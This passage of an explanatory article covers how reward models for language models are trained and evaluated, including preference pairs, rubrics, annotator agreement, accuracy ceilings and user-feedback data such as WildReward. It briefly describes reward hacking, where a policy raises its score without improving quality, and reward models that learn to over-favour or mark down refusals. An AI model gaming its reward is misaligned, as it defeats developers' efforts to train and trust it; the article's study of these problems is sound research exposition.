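# How to evaluate reward models when answers cannot be checked

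## What a reward model does, and what can stand in for an answer key

A reward model is a computer model that scores a response to a prompt, or picks the best of several responses, as a stand-in for human judgement. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the scores to train a language model to give better responses, or to choose among responses it has already written. The reward model is usually a language model too, adapted to score text instead of writing it.

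Text generation needs a stand-in of this kind because text has no built-in score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word, which is added to the text to form the new state. Only the reward is missing, because a paragraph of advice has no outcome equivalent to winning a game of Go. A developer can write a rule that checks the result of a sum or a piece of code, but for most other requests the reward has to come from data about what people think is good.

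Researchers first tried simpler stand-ins. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes how earlier translation and summarisation systems were rewarded for using the same words as a reference text, and learned to produce clumsy sentences that contained those words. Christiano and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, for games and robotics. Leike and colleagues proposed dedicated reward models in 2018. Stiennon and colleagues used the approach for summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for general instructions in 2022, with InstructGPT. According to Gehrmann, the InstructGPT paper does not evaluate its reward model.

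Such an evaluation is hard even when the problem has a known answer. Suppose a pupil adds the numerators and the denominators and writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. One tutor replies that the answer is 5/6. Another asks whether a half and a third are pieces of the same size. Both replies are accurate, so they can't be ranked by correctness. The answer key covers only the sum, and a program that searched each reply for "5/6" would give the second tutor no credit.

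### Learning from preference pairs

Developers usually train a reward model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with a label that marks one response as chosen (better) and the other as rejected (worse). The labels can come from people, from automatic checks or from another language model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a set of test comparisons for reward models, give the standard recipe. The reward model assigns a number to each response, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two numbers into a probability:

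P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose the tutor's question scores 1.8 and the bare answer 5/6 scores 1.0. Since e^1.8 is about 6.05 and e^1.0 is about 2.72, the reward model's probability that the question is labelled better is 6.05 / (6.05 + 2.72), or about 69%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives the labels in the data as high a probability as possible. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the label favoured the question and 1.17 if it favoured 5/6. In the second case, training lowers the question's score relative to the score for 5/6.

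The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so 101.8 and 101.0 would also give 69%. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a score such as −14.5 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The 69% is the predicted chance that a labeller would prefer the question. Reading it as the chance that the question teaches the pupil more assumes that the labellers knew which reply taught more, and they probably did not.

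The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labeled better. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.8. Malik and colleagues mostly compare one chosen response with three rejected ones, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%.

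### Two uses of the score

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change, so a scoring error can make only that one answer worse. However, picking the highest score favours responses that the reward model overrates, and a larger N makes it more likely that there is one among them.

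Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model itself, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The reward model's errors last longer here than in best-of-N sampling. If it overrates long replies, the policy learns to write them, and every later user gets them. In the extreme case, called reward hacking, the score rises but the quality does not.

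### Scalar, generative and rubric-based models

A scalar reward model outputs one number per response. It takes little compute to run, which matters when training requires many scores, but the number comes with no explanation. If the model scores 5/6 above the tutor's question, the developer cannot tell from the scores whether the ranking reflects directness, brevity or the mere presence of a fraction.

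A generative reward model writes out reasons before it gives a choice or a score, which takes more computation. A developer can read those reasons, but they may not be what produced the verdict. Many generative models compare two responses side by side, so the order can affect the result. Wang and colleagues count such a model as right only if it picks the better response in both orders. A judge model is a general language model that does the same job without special training, using a prompt that asks it to compare or grade responses.

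A rubric-based reward model breaks the judgement into a list of weighted criteria, and a second component, the verifier, decides which of them a response meets. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For the fractions replies, a teacher might write three criteria: states nothing false (weight 3), draws attention to the size of the pieces (2), and leaves the sum to the pupil (2). The reply that asks a question meets all three and scores 1. The bare answer, 5/6, meets only the first and scores 3/7, or 0.43. If the teacher replaces "leaves the sum to the pupil" with "gives the correct result", at weight 3, the ranking reverses: the question drops to 0.63 and the bare answer rises to 0.75. People can still disagree about how to teach, but the disagreement is now over the choice of criteria, where they can see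 it and argue about it.

How well rubrics work depends heavily on who or what writes them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports an average of 89.4 over four reward-model benchmarks for its rubric-based method, 5.1 points above the strongest open scalar model, and a smaller gain (71.3 against 68.4) when the method supplied the reward for training. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) strongly favour rubrics, but their survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, relays a finding that carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of judge models, from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) looks at questions that the available evidence cannot answer, and gives a case in which a generated rubric scores an unsupported inference above a response that honestly admits this.

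### Three situations without ground truth

Ground truth is an answer or outcome that determines whether a response is right, regardless of anyone's preference. People say a task lacks ground truth in three different situations, and the evaluator's options depend on which one applies.

Sometimes a right answer exists, but checking it takes more time or knowledge than the labeller has. One prompt in the collection by Malik and colleagues asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. A rejected response is fluent and looks plausible but includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. A hurried labeller who does not follow cricket may well miss this, though anyone could catch it with a rulebook and ten minutes. Because the rules can settle any disagreement about the bonus, more time and better-informed labellers will improve the labels here.

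In teaching, and in much advice, the outcome comes long after the reward model has to produce its score. The tutor will learn whether the question helped when the pupil tries 1/4 + 1/5 next week. There is a right answer, but labellers can't find it by rereading the two replies. They can only predict the outcome, and they could all be wrong.

In other cases, people want different things and nobody is mistaken. Wang and colleagues observe that the most popular comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on the mathematics section of StackExchange it tends to be the most correct. People can also differ in this way over policy choices. In the safety part of *RewardBench 2*, the chosen response to a request for help with a homemade tattoo gun is a refusal that cites the real risk of infection. Someone who makes tattoo equipment as a hobby might still prefer instructions with a warning,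 and no further fact about infections would show which response a language model ought to give. When annotators disagree about a case like this, asking more of them shows how opinion is divided but doesn't settle which response is better.

In the fractions example, the outcome comes late and people want different things. Nobody yet knows which reply leads to more learning, and a parent checking homework at bedtime may want 5/6, while the teacher wants the question.

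Published work does not always distinguish these meanings. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines its subject as domains in which nobody can directly validate response quality against ground truth, but then uses "ground truth" for the label that records which of two responses somebody preferred. This doesn't affect the method, but it might confuse readers. A reward model that scores 90% against such labels has matched the recorded preference nine times in ten, which does not show that it was right that often.

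### Four substitutes for the answer key

The most common substitute is human agreement. Several people compare the responses, and the evaluator uses their majority or unanimous verdict as the label. This can establish what those people prefer on those prompts, but not whether the preferred response is true or works. For example, five labellers who dislike being questioned could all agree on 5/6. Malik and colleagues avoid preference labels for roughly this reason, since such labels make somebody's taste the target.

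Requiring annotators to agree can also discard useful information. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract about 1.2 million short criteria, such as "clarity", from annotators' written comments. They kept a criterion only if every other annotator of the response had raised something similar, which left about 100,000. They knowingly accepted this loss to keep out individual quirks, but the rule also removes sound points that only one careful annotator noticed.

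An evaluator can instead make a response worse on purpose, so that its label is known from how it was made. For their factuality comparisons, Malik and colleagues told language models to add subtle errors, then had two other models check each response and used it only where both checks agreed. For another part of the test, they altered the prompt slightly so that the response would answer a related but different question. For example, when the original prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, a rejected response discusses the environmental damage. They checked the altering procedure by hand but not every response it produced, so a few labels may be wrong.

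Comparisons of this sort show whether a reward model notices a particular defect, but not how it ranks two sound responses. If we added a third reply to the pupil, "2/5 is right, well done", any decent reward model should rank it last, but that result would not settle the order of the other two replies.

Expert standards are a closer substitute for an answer key. Experts can write the criteria, or they can write responses that serve as the better half of each pair. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) used 482 tutoring exchanges in which expert teachers had revised novices' replies. The novices tended to give the answer away, while the experts hinted, asked questions or had the pupil explain the faulty step. On these pairs, general-purpose reward models that did well on chat comparisons barely beat guessing, while a small model that the researchers trained on teaching data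 picked the expert's reply 84% of the time. Evidently, a good chat response differs from a good tutoring response. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) also finds a gap in rated quality between experts and novices responding to the same student mistakes.

Expert standards can establish that a response fits a profession's idea of good work, but not that the idea is correct. Chen and colleagues cite work that compared the criteria in a rubric with business conversion rates, which measure how often customers do what the seller hoped. Some criteria tracked the outcome well and others hardly at all, although such criteria usually come from experts' intuition about quality. Experts may also recognise quality more reliably than they can itemise it. In JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks described in the same survey, rubric scores recovered the quality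 ranking with a correlation of only 0.150, while direct comparison of pairs reached 0.908. Experts are also expensive, and HealthBench, a medical test, needed 262 physicians to write its 48,562 criteria.

Later outcomes are the closest measure of what a tutor or adviser is meant to achieve. If pupils who received the question do better on a test a week later, that is evidence of learning rather than someone's opinion of it. Macina and colleagues accept this, and offer their reward model as a way to decide which tutoring systems are worth studying with real pupils, because such studies are slow and expensive and must meet strict ethics and privacy requirements.

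Even so, an outcome is evidence only about what it measures. Conversion rates measure sales, which may not have served the buyer, and a tutoring company that tracked returning customers could conclude that giving pupils the answer, 5/6, works best. An outcome also has many causes besides the reply being evaluated, including the rest of the conversation and what pupils learn in class. To show that the question caused the learning, a researcher would have to randomly assign pupils to one kind of reply or the other, then later test both groups on sums that no tutor had solved for them.

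## Collecting judgements from annotators and measuring how far they agree

Measuring later outcomes takes a long time, so developers usually ask people, called annotators, to judge responses soon after a language model has written them. The annotation protocol specifies what annotators see, which answers they can give, and how many of them judge each pair. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on how developers combine human feedback, cites work by Ali and colleagues in which the rating scale and the handling of disagreement changed how the trained language model behaved.

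### Choices in an annotation protocol

A developer can hire crowd workers or experts as annotators. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, used 189 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs, used roughly 1,000 US-based workers hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI. Experts cost more, and for *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) paid professional designers about $90 an hour to compare computer-generated posters, logos and other graphic designs.

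Experts help most when the annotator needs knowledge to see which response is right, as with the invented cricket rule. They can still disagree on matters of taste. Five designers judged each of Zhu and colleagues' pairs and split 3–2 on 47% of them, compared with the 62.5% expected if they had chosen at random.

Annotators can compare two responses directly or rate each one separately. MultiPref's annotators picked the better response or declared a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators gave each response a score from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the difference between the scores serves as the preference. Separate ratings can show that both responses are bad, which a comparison can't. However, one person's 3 may be another's 4, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose yes/no questions for their criteria. Taking the difference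 between one person's two ratings reduces this problem, since a harsh annotator is probably harsh to both responses.

Some protocols don't allow ties. Zhu and colleagues' designers could click only "I prefer left" or "I prefer right". Every pair gets a label, but a designer who sees no difference has to pick one anyway, and that choice looks like any other preference in the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is a general problem. Some answers express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on how the question is put, and some no preference at all. A tie button would identify some of the weak or absent preferences. Developers could also show annotators some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order, and count how many choices change.

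A fixed budget can pay for either more pairs or more annotators per pair. With only one annotator per pair, researchers cannot tell a disputed label from an obvious one. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five.

Finally, annotators can record their reasons. If two annotators prefer the tutor's question and a third prefers the bare answer, 5/6, a written comment may show that the third misread the question or thought the pupil was in a hurry. Wang and colleagues used data with comments of 2 to 10 sentences from more than 7,000 people. A developer can also state the criterion in advance, so that everyone judges the same thing. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, training on pairs with opposite preferences led the models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Stating which preference applied to each pair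 helped avoid this.

### Cohen's kappa

Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs, so a raw agreement rate means little without a baseline. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

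Suppose Ann and Ben judge the same 100 pairs, in which one tutor asks a question and the other gives the answer. Both prefer the question 40 times and both prefer the answer 30 times, so they agree on 70 pairs. Ann prefers the question 60 times overall and Ben 50 times. If their choices were independent, both would pick the question on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and the answer on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

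Kappa can be low when raw agreement is high. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four language models graded whether retrieved documents supported the claims in legal answers. Any two of them agreed 84.3% of the time on average, but kappa was lower than for the other qualities they graded, because 86% of responses had the label "fully supported". Two graders who used that label at random 86% of the time would both use it on 74% of responses. (The graders were also all language models, which may share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence about what people would say.)

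Other versions of kappa handle finer scales or, like Fleiss' kappa, more than two annotators. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428 for 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each judged by three experts from a pool of 16. Agreement varied by topic, from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts.

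Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scales. It squares the distance between two answers, so a disagreement of two steps counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The sum of these squares is divided by the sum expected from chance, and the result is subtracted from 1. Kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the squared disagreement was still 73% and 61% of the chance level, respectively.

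### Why annotators disagree

These two figures come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Earlier public datasets had either a single annotator per example or only a combined label. Zhang and colleagues released the individual judgements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with help from the datasets' creators, but collected no new ones.

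They call a pair diverging if the annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The two datasets also differed in their prompts, number of annotators and way of recording a preference, so the higher percentage doesn't show that MultiPref's annotators had more varied tastes.

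To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then used the list to label 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What differs between the responses | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | How they interpret an ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
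| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Use of lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge they assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether or how they refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether they claim that the task is impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | One complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
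| Refuse vs. refuse | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences between people rather than careless work. The table supports this, but the samples are small, and the three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They also inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the annotators. About a quarter of the HelpSteer2 disagreements involve errors in the responses, and a better-informed annotator might resolve these. In one example, a user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a group in number theory, and each response names an algorithm that does something else.

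Zhu and colleagues tried to separate noise from conflicting tastes by counting cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Random votes on four images would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts, while the designers' votes produced one for between 6% and 15%, depending on the criterion. The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak ranking, with individual noise, and don't form rival camps. But the test can't distinguish a shared taste from a two-way split, such as one between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. If five designers hold only two different rankings, at least three of them share one, and the majority vote follows that ranking without any cycle.

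### How reward models handle disputed pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on the majority labels in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on held-out pairs. The models were about as decisive when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On MultiPref, the average Bradley-Terry probability they gave to the higher-scored response was 80% for disputed pairs and 79% for agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it was 72% and 75%.

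Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the models less decisive on both kinds of pair, but did little to separate the two. The averages on MultiPref fell to 67% and 66%.

Judge models did no better. With a widely used prompt, a judge model picked a winner in 73% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and 74% of those where they diverged. Picking a winner when annotators disagree can penalise a developer for a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 prompts they predicted to be most divisive in WildBench, a test that uses real user requests and a judge model. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied with the request and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six ambiguous cases, a language model asked the user what they meant, and its response lost in five of them.

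### Distributional reward models

Zhang and colleagues address this with a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response. Their mean-variance model outputs an average score and a variance, which measures how much people's opinions of the response differ. For two responses, these outputs give a bell curve of possible score differences. The researchers divide the curve at fixed points, so that a difference below 0.5 in either direction means a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference, and 1.5 or more a significant one. Training adjusts the model until the area in each region is close to the share of annotators who gave that answer.

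Suppose the tutor's question scores 0.3 higher than the bare answer on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.4, the model predicts that 67% of annotators will call it a tie and almost nobody will feel strongly. If the standard deviation is 1.8, it predicts that 25% will strongly prefer the question and 16% will strongly prefer the answer. A scalar model gives a gap of 0.3 in both cases.

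HelpSteer2's separate ratings allow another version, which predicts how many annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5. A response likely to get both 1s and 5s is divisive.

The researchers measured how well each model identified diverging pairs using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this case, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the standard models, a small gap between the two responses' scores counted as a sign of disagreement, and their AUROC was 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The mean-variance model reached 0.615 on MultiPref and the ratings version reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, each a gain of about 0.16.

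An AUROC of 0.648 means that the model puts a diverging pair and an agreed pair in the wrong order about one time in three. That may be good enough to choose pairs for extra annotation, but not to decide which labels to trust. Predicting the spread didn't make the models better at picking the preferred response. On MultiPref, the mean-variance model's accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 66.3% for the standard model.

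Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a variance can't be learned from pair labels that record only which response won. Doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves the predicted share of votes unchanged, so the data can't show which version is right. This objection applies mainly to an older mean-variance method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues' own model also learns from ties and from whether a preference is slight or significant, and the same doubling would change how many ties it predicts.

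Fang and colleagues add two rough labels to each response, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. Models trained on MultiPref with these labels reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, compared with 71.7% for a standard model. However, the labels came from another reward model or from large language models, so part of the gain may come from this extra supervision, which the standard model lacked, and not from modelling disagreement.

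The same study compares training a standard model on the share of votes for each response with training it on the majority label alone. With MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on a separate set of human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). With HelpSteer3, a successor to HelpSteer2, vote shares gave slightly higher accuracy on both. Neither method was consistently more accurate, but the models trained on majority labels tended to give less reliable probabilities.

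A bell curve also has only one peak. If half the annotators give a response 1 and half give it 5, the curve is centred on 3, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a model that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating the process gives a distribution of scores that can have several peaks. Wang, He and colleagues checked the model against repeated human annotations and report that its output had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more.

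*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses several reward models instead of one. If 70% of annotators prefer the tutor's question, reward models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. The researchers prove that a fairly small set of models can come close to matching the annotators' split, on average across pairs. But the individual models don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of opinion would produce the same vote shares.

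### The accuracy ceiling

Disagreement among annotators limits how accurate any reward model can appear. Suppose people split 90/10 on half of the pairs and 60/40 on the other half, and a perfect model always picks the response most people prefer. Its measured accuracy depends on where the labels come from.

If each label comes from one random person, the model matches it on 90% of the clear pairs and 60% of the contested ones, or 75% overall. If each label is the majority vote of three people, the panel agrees with the population's majority on 97.2% of the clear pairs and 64.8% of the contested ones (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the model matches 81% of the labels overall.

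| Comparison | 90/10 pairs | 60/40 pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random people with each other | 82% | 52% | 67% |
| Perfect model with one random person | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Perfect model with the majority of three | 97% | 65% | 81% |
| Perfect model with the majority of five | 99% | 68% | 84% |
| Perfect model with three people, unanimous pairs only | 99.9% | 77% | 94% |

The model and the population are the same throughout. Larger panels raise the ceiling because their majority matches the population's more often, not because people agree more. Keeping only unanimous pairs raises it further by discarding half of the data, including 72% of the contested pairs.

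The table also shows why a perfect model can score higher than the rate at which two people agree. One or both people may hold the minority view, while a perfect model always agrees with the majority. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* mistakenly treats the 71.4% agreement between two experts as a practical upper bound, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. But 71.4% is the ceiling only if experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair of answers. If they split about 83/17 on every pair, two experts still agree 71.4% of the time, but a perfect model would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time. Without more detail about the votes, the model could be 6 or 26 points below the ceiling.

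*UrbanAlign* (2026), a study of how people judge street photographs, has a similar problem. It randomly splits the annotators for each pair into two groups and measures how often the groups' majorities agree. For judgements of safety they agreed 81.6% of the time, and the paper suggests that this category is fully solved because the model scored 81.8%. But a model could score higher than the groups' agreement rate, because both majorities are noisy. In the example above, two panels of three would agree with each other 74% of the time, while the best possible model would agree with one such panel 81% of the time.

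Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a ceiling with every accuracy figure, and give 74.1% as the accuracy of a single designer. They describe this as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. Without that vote, a 3–2 split becomes either a 2–2 tie or a 3–1 vote against the designer. If ties count as half, the figure drops to about 60%, which readers can check because the researchers published how often the designers split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Their small trained model scored 61.1%, which is well below a typical designer if the designer's own vote is included and about level with one if it isn't.

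### What to publish with a dataset

The developers of a preference dataset should therefore publish:

- Each annotator's vote on each pair, including ties and the strength of the preference, with a code in place of the annotator's name. Codes make it possible to spot unusual annotators. In Zhu and colleagues' study, one designer in each group of five was involved in most of the sharpest disagreements.
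- The rule that turned the votes into a label, including what happened to ties.
- How many pairs they removed because annotators disagreed, and the level of agreement before and after. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports high agreement, with a value of 0.701 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. It also reports removing 15% of samples for lack of consensus, and the alpha is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes them. The original release of HelpSteer2 also left out samples with high disagreement.
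- How often annotators used each label, because kappa depends on it.
- The instructions, the answers that annotators could choose from, and how the developers recruited and paid them.
- If possible, some repeat judgements by the same annotators, to show how stable their answers are.

An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret from the final labels alone. In the example above, it would be close to the ceiling for majority votes of three people, 14 points below the ceiling for unanimous pairs, and above the ceiling for single votes. On a large test set, a score above the ceiling would most likely mean that the test labels had leaked into the training data.

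## Using conversations and feedback from users

Annotators judge answers to other people's questions, but once a chatbot is in public use, the developer can also learn from the people who asked the questions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that users are the better guide, because annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities. Users also know things that annotators have to guess, such as how much detail the user needed. But users can be as wrong about facts as annotators, and most leave no feedback.

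Some feedback is explicit, such as a vote or a thumbs-up. Developers infer implicit feedback from users' behaviour, such as copying a response or asking the same question again.

### What each signal measures

Some chatbots occasionally show two responses and ask the user to pick one. Each vote records which response the user liked more on reading it, giving the developer a preference pair with the same weaknesses as one from an annotator. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI looks at such votes, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns, when it tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users.

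A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response and shows that the user felt strongly enough to click. Han and colleagues studied a similar signal, the hearts that users can leave on responses from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of responses got one. Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Users often left them when saying goodbye, so a heart may reflect the user's view of the whole conversation.

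The researchers also checked whether these clicks predict who keeps using the chatbot. New users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The link is weak, since 10 percentage points is a very large difference for such a rare signal. It is also only a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may both click hearts and come back.

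Copying a response suggests that the user found it useful, but people also copy responses to check them elsewhere or to show a friend a funny mistake. Many also read a useful answer without copying it.

Regenerating a response or typing the same request again suggests that the user wanted something different, but it can also mean that they wanted more of the same. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked for 20 summer camp themes, then 20 more creative ones, then another 20. This user may have disliked the lists or wanted 60 ideas.

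The user's next message carries the most information, because the user can say exactly what was wrong with the answer. But satisfied users often leave without replying, so complaints outnumber praise, and many users who do reply move on to another topic.

All of these signals measure what the user thinks at the time. With homework due, the pupil who added the fractions wrongly would probably vote for the bare answer, 5/6, give it a thumbs-up and copy it, and might reply to the tutor's question with "just tell me". Every signal would then count in favour of the bare answer, even though it may teach the pupil less than the question.

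### WildReward's training data

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on users' next messages instead of preference pairs. They started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and kept the English and Chinese ones. They removed requests that involved images, outside tools or missing documents, and conversations with more than 20 turns of history.

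The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. They read 200 of these messages and found that 86% of the neutral ones were new requests, while the rest were related questions that might show interest in the response.

To turn the full collection into training data, they took four steps:

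1. gpt-oss-120b sorted the follow-ups into five classes: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement (such as an enthusiastic question that builds on the response) and explicit satisfaction.
2. The researchers relabelled a neutral message as positive if it was similar in meaning to a positive message within two turns. They checked this rule on 20 examples and it held for 18 of them. It added 12,310 positive cases, an increase of 29%.
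3. gpt-oss-120b reviewed the negative cases for complaints about justified refusals, such as a user's anger when ChatGPT declined to help with something illegal. This led to about 572 corrections.
4. The researchers dropped the remaining neutral cases. This left about 186,000 cases in four classes, numbered from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

The reward model learns these classes through ordinal regression, which uses their order without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For each response, the model estimates the probabilities that the class is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

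In training, the penalty is the sum of three terms, one for each probability. If the true class is 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, and the penalty is −log(0.9) − log(0.6) − log(1 − 0.1), or about 0.72. Each label applies to a single response, so the developer doesn't need a second response for comparison.

### WildReward's results

Peng and colleagues trained two versions, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with eight other reward models on standard tests, most of which measure pairwise accuracy. The table shows the 8B version's accuracy on each test and the best result among the other eight models.

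| Test | WildReward-8B | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward came first on two of the seven tests, the hard part of RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE. Both measure accuracy, and the RM-Bench part does so when style and length favour the factually worse response. The researchers suggest that users complain about long, wrong answers, which would teach the model not to prefer an answer for its length. That is plausible, but the advantage could also come from Qwen3, the 2025 language model WildReward is built on. The other reward models date from 2024 and mostly use older language models. Training Qwen3 on ordinary preference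 pairs and running the same tests would show how much of the advantage comes from the user data.

The researchers also used WildReward to train a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. The policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and the responses WildReward scored highest and lowest formed the pair. The policy's average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, an older reward model, was used to choose the pairs. The largest gains were on two tests in which another language model judged the responses, so these gains don't show that users would prefer the new policy.

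The 572 corrections for justified refusals made up only 0.3% of the training data, but including them raised the 4B model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on pairs where a refusal is the right response. On pairs where the request is harmless and should be answered, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrections therefore made the model favour refusals more in general, including some that it should have marked down. The average of the two accuracies still rose from about 63% to 81%.

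Leaving out step 2 instead of step 3 also lowered the refusal figure, to 68.3%, although step 2 has nothing to do with refusals. This suggests that the figure is sensitive to changes in the training data. Repeating each training run a few times would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

Han and colleagues had a similar problem with a reward model that predicts whether users will react to a response with a heart. It gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward model to counteract the problem.

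### How much of WildReward comes from users

WildReward learns from users' feedback through labels that a language model assigns, although Peng and colleagues describe the learning as direct. Some of the labels may not reflect the user's opinion at all.

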